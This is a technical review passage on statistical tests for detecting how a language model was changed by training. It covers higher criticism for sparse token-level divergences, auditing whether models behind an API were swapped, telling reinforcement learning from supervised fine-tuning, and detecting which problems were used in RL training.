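The 20 swaps in the example are so large that the biggest divergence alone would reveal a change. The swaps are harder to find if the tester can see the base model's probabilities but can only sample tokens from the trained model. Suppose the tester takes five samples at each of the 1,000 positions. Under the base model, the chance that all five are "wait" at a given position is 0.000076. The usual Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests requires a p-value below 0.00005, so even this most extreme result isn't significant on its own.

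Counting the unusual positions makes the evidence clear. The probability that at least four of the five samples are "wait" is 0.0022 under the base model and 0.74 under the trained model. Across 1,000 positions, we would expect about 2 results this extreme if nothing had changed, and about 17 with 20 swaps.

Higher criticism turns this idea into a formal test. The statistician John Tukey introduced it with a story about a researcher who runs 250 tests and is pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea from one significance level to a whole range. If $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of $N$ p-values, the statistic is

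$$HC = \max_{i}\; \sqrt{N}\,\frac{i/N - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

where $i$ usually runs up to half of $N$. The numerator compares the share of p-values at or below $p_{(i)}$ with the share expected by chance. In the example, the 17 positions with a p-value of 0.0022 give a score of about 9.9. For 1,000 independent tests, simulations in Donoho and Jin (2014), *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, put the 5% critical value at 4.77. It is 3.17 for a version that ignores p-values below $1/N$, which can make the score unstable.

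The 2004 paper also proves when such changes are detectable. It assumes that unchanged positions have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fraction $N^{-\beta}$ of positions have an average shifted by $\sqrt{2r\log N}$. For a very large number of positions, reliable detection requires

$$r > \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2 & \text{if } \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

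Higher criticism reaches this limit and does not require the number of changed positions or the size of the change as inputs. A test based on the single largest score reaches it only when $\beta$ is at least 0.75. With 20 changes in 1,000 positions, $\beta$ is 0.57, and the formulas give a minimum detectable shift of 0.96 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.27 for the largest score. Real tests of this length need bigger shifts because the formulas are asymptotic in $N$. With only about five changes, the two tests have the same limit, and the largest-score test is simpler.

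### Dependent positions

These critical values assume independent tests, but the tokens in a response depend on each other. If a phrase occurs 20 times in a solution, one change in how the model uses it could appear as 20 changed positions. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) explains that the standard statistic performs poorly in correlated noise because it treats each test separately, and develops a version that uses the correlations.

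For text, it is more practical to estimate the critical value from complete documents. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) apply higher criticism to the related problem of finding a few human-written sentences in an article by a language model. They calculate a p-value for each sentence by comparing its predictability with that of other sentences of the same length, then combine the p-values across the article. Dependence between nearby sentences has little effect on the critical value, but other kinds of dependence can weaken the test. They therefore recommend setting the critical value using whole articles known to be unedited.

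A tester comparing two models could set the threshold by scoring each complete response twice with the base model and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting statistics. Using complete responses preserves the dependence between tokens in the null distribution. Responses to the same problem also tend to be similar, so 32 responses to each of 30 problems are closer to 30 independent observations than to 960.

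Real data can also differ from theory in other ways. In the 2014 paper, Donoho and Jin analysed gene activity in leukaemia patients and got a p-value of about 0.00005 from a theoretical null distribution, but shuffling the data gave about 0.01, 200 times as large.

### Incomplete probabilities and missing models

Many interfaces return only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If a token appears in one model's list but not the other's, we can't calculate its exact contribution to the divergence. We can instead keep the tokens that appear in both lists and merge everything else into a single "other" category. Merging outcomes can't increase KL or JS divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. But if the two lists have no token in common, this bound is zero, even though the models' top predictions clearly differ.

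The base model may also be unavailable, or the tester may have the wrong version. A developer might publish a model before SFT and another after reinforcement learning, but not the checkpoint in between. Comparing the two published models would combine the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. Replacing the missing checkpoint with a similar model is also risky, since Shen and colleagues found concentrated disagreements even between models of different sizes.

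A tester who has the base model but only text from the trained one can only measure the text's surprisal, the negative log of the probability the base model assigns to it. In the 1,000-token example, the swaps make this 21.8 nats higher on average than for the base model's own text. But surprisal also varies a lot between responses. If it varied independently at each token with a standard deviation of 0.7 nats, the total would have a standard deviation of 22 nats, about the same size as the effect. With ten responses, the average difference would be about three standard deviations from zero. The tester still couldn't tell which positions had changed, because ordinary random sampling also produces high-surprisal tokens.

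### Auditing a model through an interface

Researchers have developed cheaper tests for the related problem of checking whether a company has changed or replaced the model behind an interface. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output with its log-probabilities. For each token in the returned lists, the test averages the log-probabilities separately before and after a possible change, then averages the absolute differences across tokens. To check whether the result could be noise, it shuffles the "before" and "after" labels many times and recalculates the difference.

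*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a test that doesn't need access to token probabilities. It searches for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, then samples the model's output on those prompts at the lowest available temperature. At a temperature of 1, moving two tied scores apart by 0.05 changes the probabilities from 50–50 to about 51–49. At a temperature of 0.01, the same shift makes one token appear more than 99% of the time. A tiny change to the model can therefore make one of the two tokens disappear from the samples.

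Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, also use only text. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option with stored results from a trusted source. They use five such questions and combine the p-values with the Cauchy combination test:

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

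Very small p-values dominate the sum. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. The approximation also tolerates dependence between the questions, so the method is a possible alternative to higher criticism for token positions.

Two other methods require a local copy of the model that the company claims to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one response per request with many from the local copy and checks whether its rank among them looks random. Token-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, repeats the company's random sampling with the same seed and measures how far each token is from the one the local copy would have chosen.

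The table gives the error rates the researchers report. The AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Data for one check | Changes tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 20 requests, one token each | Small changes to 5 models | AUC 0.915 |
| B3IT | 15 requests, one token each | Small changes to 9 models | AUC 0.9 |
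| Miao and colleagues | 250 requests | Replacement by a different model | over 99.5% correct for the four models studied in detail |
| Token-DiFR | 300 tokens | Compression of the weights to 4 bits | AUC above 0.999 |

The first three methods compare against stored results or earlier requests. B3IT stores 50 samples per prompt, and Miao and colleagues store 1,000 per question. Some of the changes were tiny. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning on one example, with an AUC of 0.87. Log-probability tracking had more trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changed the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

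The averages can hide false alarms. In Miao and colleagues' test, only one of the 16 comparisons for each claimed model is a true match, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would lower the overall score by 0.3 points. With B3IT, three samples from two equally likely tokens are all the same a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed, so the method combines five prompts. With ten samples per prompt, the chance of identical samples would fall to 0.2%.

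These methods also don't work on every interface, and their results can be hard to interpret. In the 2025 study, only 23% of the working interfaces on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for language models, returned log-probabilities. In the 2026 study, B3IT found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 interfaces tested. Most of the methods can't distinguish a new model from a new system prompt or different software. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 interfaces over several months, but the providers that replied wouldn't say what had happened.

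None of these experiments compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to the same average entropy. Their sensitivity to small changes suggests that they could detect a difference between the two models, but a response to "x" or a choice of colour can't show whether that difference is concentrated at a few positions in a piece of reasoning. To test this through a text-only interface, a tester would have to supply the response up to each position and sample the next token several times. Five samples at each of 1,000 positions would take 5,000 requests per response, and the method works only on interfaces that let the user write the start of the model's answer.

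## Whether the pattern identifies reinforcement learning as the cause

To see whether sparse changes are specific to reinforcement learning, the Qwen Pilot Team compared DAPO with SFT on the same base model and found that SFT changed many more positions. But the SFT model learned from another model's responses, while the DAPO model learned from its own, so the source of the training responses may explain the difference just as well as the reward does.

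### How SFT's changes differ

For this comparison, *Sparse but Critical* trained all of Qwen2.5-32B's parameters on 42,000 responses from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model, going through the responses five times. It then measured the JS divergence of this model and the DAPO version from the base model on AIME problems.

| Measurement | DAPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positions changed | Smaller | Larger |
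| Size of the divergences | Smaller | Larger |
| Place in the response | Mostly at the start, with a slight rise at the end | Raised throughout, with a peak at the start |
| Base entropy at high-divergence positions | Wide range | More often high |
| Overlap with the base model's top candidates | Higher | Lower |
| First choices with a very low base probability | Fewer | More |

The location of the changes is a poor guide to the training method. SFT's changes were more concentrated than DAPO's at positions with high base entropy, so finding most changes at forking tokens is no reason to prefer reinforcement learning as the explanation. The share of positions that changed separates the two models better.

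The team suggests that SFT's changes may be concentrated at uncertain positions partly because of the text itself. Each trained model wrote its own responses, and the SFT model's responses may be unfamiliar to the base model, making its predictions less certain. The SFT model itself had much lower entropy than the base model at the positions that changed.

The team also measured how far reinforcement learning and SFT moved the models' weights, using the same amount of data and number of steps for each. In Qwen2.5-32B, the average change was about 0.29% of the average weight's size after reinforcement learning and 0.69% after SFT. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 0.27% and 1.9%. SFT therefore moved the weights about 2.4 to 7 times as far.

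This suggests SFT may change more positions partly because it changes the model more overall. Suppose the base model is evenly split between two tokens, and training moves the gap between their scores by 3. The JS divergence is then 0.145 nats, above the usual threshold of 0.1. If training moves the gap by only 0.3, the divergence is 0.003. A short SFT run could therefore leave very few positions above the threshold even if it changes many of them slightly.

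A fairer comparison would measure the share of total divergence at, say, the top 1% of positions. If a shorter run shrinks all the divergences by about the same factor, this share stays the same.

No single cutoff for the number of changed positions would identify RLVR either. DAPO changed far more positions than SimpleRL, and RLRT far more than GRPO. Reinforcement learning therefore can't be ruled out by a dense pattern or proved by a sparse one.

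### Reward or self-written text

We can use the gradient formula to separate the effect of the reward from that of the text. Suppose the model gives token $j$ a probability of $p_j$ at some position, and the training text continues with that token a share $q_j$ of the time. SFT's average push on the token's score is then

$$q_j - p_j$$

Text written by another model produces a nonzero push wherever the two models' token probabilities differ, including at choices of wording that don't affect the answer. If the model wrote the text itself and nobody filtered it, $q_j$ equals $p_j$ on average, so the push is zero everywhere.

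Now suppose the developer keeps only the model's correct responses. If $c_j$ is the chance of a correct answer after token $j$, and $\bar{c}$ is the average chance at the position, the kept responses contain token $j$ with a frequency of $p_jc_j/\bar{c}$. The push becomes

$$\frac{p_j\,(c_j - \bar{c})}{\bar{c}}$$

This has the same form as the RLVR push derived earlier, $p_j(A_j-\bar{A})$, because with a reward of 0 or 1 the average advantage rises in proportion to the chance of success. SFT on a model's own correct responses should therefore at first change the same positions as RLVR, in the same direction.

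In both of the table's examples, the model writes "so" 80% of the time and an alternative 20% of the time. In the first, the alternative is "thus", which works exactly as well as "so". In the second, it is "wait", which leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, compared with only 20% for "so". The figures are the average push on the alternative's score, assuming the choice comes at the start of the response.

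| Training | "thus" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's text, which uses the alternative 70% of the time | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| SFT on the model's own text, unfiltered | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on the model's own correct responses | 0 | +0.23 |
| GRPO | 0 | +0.14 |

On this account, sparse changes come from combining self-written text with a reward. Training on its own text keeps the model from copying another model's wording, and the reward determines which of its own choices become more common. A sparse pattern would then be evidence that a model learned from graded samples of its own work, whether through SFT or reinforcement learning.

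In on-policy distillation, the student learns from its own responses, but training pushes it toward the teacher wherever the two disagree. Training on self-written text may therefore not be enough to keep the changes sparse, though they could still be fairly sparse if the two models make similar predictions. Shen and colleagues found concentrated disagreements even between Qwen models of very different sizes.

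The formulas give only the average update at the start of training. With few responses per problem, the responses that are kept also contain accidental choices of wording, and SFT reinforces these on every pass through the same data. RLVR has similar sampling noise, but it samples new responses throughout training, and wrong answers that share the same wording partly cancel the effect. SFT on the model's own responses could therefore change more positions than RLVR, even though the two start out the same way.

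The comparison on Qwen2.5-32B can't show how large these effects are because the two models differ in who wrote their training text, how the developers selected it and how the training used it. A third version, trained with SFT on Qwen2.5-32B's own correct responses, would help separate the effects. If its changes were as sparse as DAPO's, sparsity would not distinguish reinforcement learning from this kind of SFT.

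The earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT that the team cites relied mainly on performance across tasks, forgetting, parameter changes and overall KL divergence. These measures can show that one method changes a model less than the other, but not whether the changes are concentrated at a few token positions or spread across many.

### What the signed difference reveals about the reward

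The signed log-probability difference offers a more specific test, because in one idealised case it reveals the reward itself. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty with weight $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - b\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a whole response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The best possible model multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/b}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

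$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{b} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the problem. The left side is the sum of the signed differences over all tokens in the response, so a tester can calculate it from the two models' probabilities.

With a reward of 0 or 1, this sum can take only two values for each problem. If the base model solves a problem 8% of the time and $b$ is 0.45, the sum is 1.72 for every correct response and −0.51 for every wrong one, regardless of length or wording. These values differ by $1/b$, or about 2.22.

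The formula also predicts where the changes fall. If the reference model has a chance $c$ of finishing correctly from some point in the text, define

$$V = 1 + c\,(e^{1/b} - 1)$$

A token's signed difference is $\log(V_{\text{after}}/V_{\text{before}})$. In the earlier example, the chance of success is 28% before the choice, 60% after "wait" and 20% after "so". With $b$ at 0.45, the signed differences are +0.59 for "wait" and −0.22 for "so", and the probability of "wait" rises from 20% to 36%. If "so" and "thus" lead to equal chances of success, neither token's probability changes.

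A tester could therefore collect many responses to a problem, add up the signed differences for each one, and check whether correct responses have consistently higher sums than wrong ones. SFT on another model's text should give less consistent results, because a wrong response that sounds like the other model could also have a high sum.

This test needs an independent way to check the answers. For any trained model, we can define a reward as $b$ times its log-ratio to the reference, and the model will be optimal for that reward. An SFT model therefore has an implied reward too, even though it wasn't trained with one. Even a clear separation between correct and wrong responses wouldn't distinguish RLVR from SFT on the model's own correct responses, because both make correct responses more likely.

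Real training may also end far from the optimum. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, write GRPO's coefficient for each token, leaving out clipping, as

$$\hat{A} + b\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1\right)$$

When a token's probability has doubled, the penalty contributes $-0.5b$. If $b$ is small, this is much weaker than a typical advantage, so a run can easily end before the reward and the penalty balance.

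DAPO has no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Without a penalty, every model that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides probability among the correct responses. The signed differences therefore depend on the starting model, the clipping limits and the length of the run as well as the reward.

Preserving entropy can complicate the test too. If the objective also includes a bonus of weight $\lambda$ for the entropy of whole responses, the optimum becomes

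$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{b+\lambda} - \frac{\lambda}{b+\lambda}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \text{constant}$$

The middle term adds more to responses that were less likely under the reference model, whether or not they are correct. With $b$ at 0.45 and $\lambda$ at 0.05, a correct answer adds 2 nats, and a response that was 10 nats less likely gains 1 nat for that reason alone. Log-probabilities of long responses can easily differ by more than 10 nats, so the middle term could hide the effect of the reward. The tester can correct for this by comparing responses with similar log-probabilities under the base model. Methods that preserve entropy through clipping or modified advantages don't have an equally simple formula.

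### Testing for individual training problems

The problems that the developer used for training can also provide evidence. If a model has changed more on these problems than on similar ones it wasn't trained on, a general difference between the two models is a less likely explanation. Researchers have developed three tests that make this kind of comparison to find benchmark questions or private data in a model's RL training set.

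Self-Critique, from Tao and colleagues, relies on policy collapse, in which training narrows the model to a few ways of solving a problem. The model answers a problem by always choosing its most likely token. It then receives its own answer and a request for a different solution. The test records the token entropies $E_1$ and $E_2$ of the two answers, pads the shorter sequence with zeros, and calculates

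$$\text{score} = \cos(E_1, E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

where $|E|$ is the length of a sequence. A high score means that the second answer follows much the same pattern of certain and uncertain positions as the first, which suggests that the model practised the problem. When Tao and colleagues asked for an unconventional solution without showing the model its first answer, the test did little better than chance.

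Liu and colleagues' test, DIBA, compares the trained model with the checkpoint from just before RLVR. Both models answer each problem eight times, and a program checks the answers. The test uses each model's success rate, an estimate of the KL divergence on the trained model's responses, and two measures of how much more likely those responses have become. A classifier trained on problems with known status combines these into one score.

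*LaRA* removes key information from a problem and measures how much the model's internal activations change, in which direction, and how stable they are when the altered problem is reworded. It then compares the results with those for similar problems and for problems known to be absent from training.

| Test | Access needed | Trained models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique (Tao and colleagues) | Token probabilities | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.70 |
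| Self-Critique | Token probabilities | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.64 |
| Self-Critique | Token probabilities | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 0.60 |
| DIBA (Liu and colleagues) | Both models' probabilities and an answer checker | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.71 and 0.75 |
| DIBA | Both models' probabilities and an answer checker | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B-Instruct, DAPO | 0.83 and 0.82 |
| *LaRA* | Internal activations | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 |
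| *LaRA* | Internal activations | LIMR | 0.80 |
| *LaRA* | Internal activations | Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.54 |

The scores come from different problems and models, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Some are also very uncertain. Tao and colleagues' two AIME sets each contain only 15 practised and 15 unpractised problems. They report an AUC of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both sets, but with so few problems, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.09.

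The only direct comparison used three publicly released models. *LaRA* reports that Self-Critique scored 0.70 on Eurus but only 0.44 on LIMR and 0.42 on Olmo, both slightly worse than guessing. But the practised problems came from each model's training data, while the unpractised ones all came from AIME 2026. A test could therefore score well by detecting differences in age or style between the two groups. Perplexity alone reached 0.68 on Eurus and 0.73 on LIMR, perhaps because the base models had already seen the older problems. Running the same tests on the base models would help show how much of the signal comes from reinforcement learning.

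Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both groups from the same part of MATH, a set of competition problems. DIBA worked best on problems where training had changed the model's success rate or left it between zero and one, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.94. On problems that the model always solved before and after training, the AUC was only 0.49 to 0.55. Such problems give GRPO no learning signal, so training on them leaves little trace.

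DIBA was close to chance early in training and improved as the model became more accurate on practised problems than on new ones. A full run went through the problems 60 times, which probably made them easier to detect than after a shorter run.

The trained model's success rate was the best single feature overall, but it produced false alarms on easy problems. KL divergence was best at finding practised problems when the test allowed almost no false alarms. But DIBA averages the divergence over all tokens in a response, so it doesn't use the concentration of changes at a few positions.

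DIBA's results also hint at the kind of training. Liu and colleagues checked whether the trained models gave unusually high probability to the reference solutions of practised problems. These checks scored only 0.52 to 0.58, whereas SFT on those solutions would directly raise their probability. If a model's behaviour has changed more on a known set of problems but it doesn't favour their reference solutions, RLVR is a more likely cause than SFT on those solutions, though SFT on other responses to the same problems remains possible.

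None of the three papers tested a model whose average entropy matched the base model's. Tao and colleagues' main training runs included a small entropy bonus (weight 0.001), but their test, Self-Critique, still depends on training making the model settle on a narrow set of solutions. Training that preserves several solutions to each problem could therefore weaken the test. If training preserved only the average entropy, the model might still repeat the same solution when asked for another, and the test could still work.

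The results for DAPO, which often maintains or raises entropy, are the closest available evidence. When Tao and colleagues trained a 3B model with DAPO and with GRPO, Self-Critique scored about the same on both versions (0.60 and 0.61). DIBA scored higher on the DAPO models than on the GRPO models. By contrast, the entropy-based baselines that Liu and colleagues tried scored only 0.51 to 0.65. These results suggest that detecting practised problems doesn't depend on a large fall in average entropy, but the comparison isn't conclusive without the models' entropy values.

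A stronger KL penalty did little to hide the practised problems. The main exception was a 3B GRPO run in which DIBA found fewer of them at a very low false-alarm rate, but the penalty also prevented most of the learning in that run. Switching algorithms reduced detection more, as a classifier trained on GRPO models did much worse on DAPO models and vice versa. A tester who doesn't know the training method therefore can't rely on the reported scores.

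### Evidence from text alone

If the trained model's probabilities aren't available, its text may still show that it differs from the base model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a response from its layout, grammar, wording and meaning. With eight models from different families, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After another model paraphrased the text and a program removed its formatting and punctuation, accuracy was still 56%.

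Distinguishing a model from a lightly trained version of itself was much harder. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 1,200 mathematics examples with LoRA, then varied the strength of the change from 5% to 100%. All the models answered the same 799 general prompts. Classifiers using a single type of feature distinguished trained from untrained Llama 58% to 60% of the time and Qwen 68% to 70%, averaged over the strengths. Guessing would give 50%. Neighbouring strengths were harder to tell apart, at 51% to 53% for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen.

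These figures are for single responses, but a tester could combine many. If each judgement were independent and 60% accurate, a majority vote over 101 responses would be right about 98% of the time. However, the classifier first needs labelled examples from both models, and the prompts have to allow responses to vary. In the eight-model test, accuracy was 95% on requests for arguments or advice but only 36% on requests to rewrite a given passage.

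The fine-tuning in this experiment was SFT, so the results don't show how well the method would recognise RLVR. Some RLVR models would be easy to identify, such as Zhang and colleagues' model, which usually opens with "Alright". But that opening is specific to one model, and SFT on responses that start with "Alright" would produce it too.
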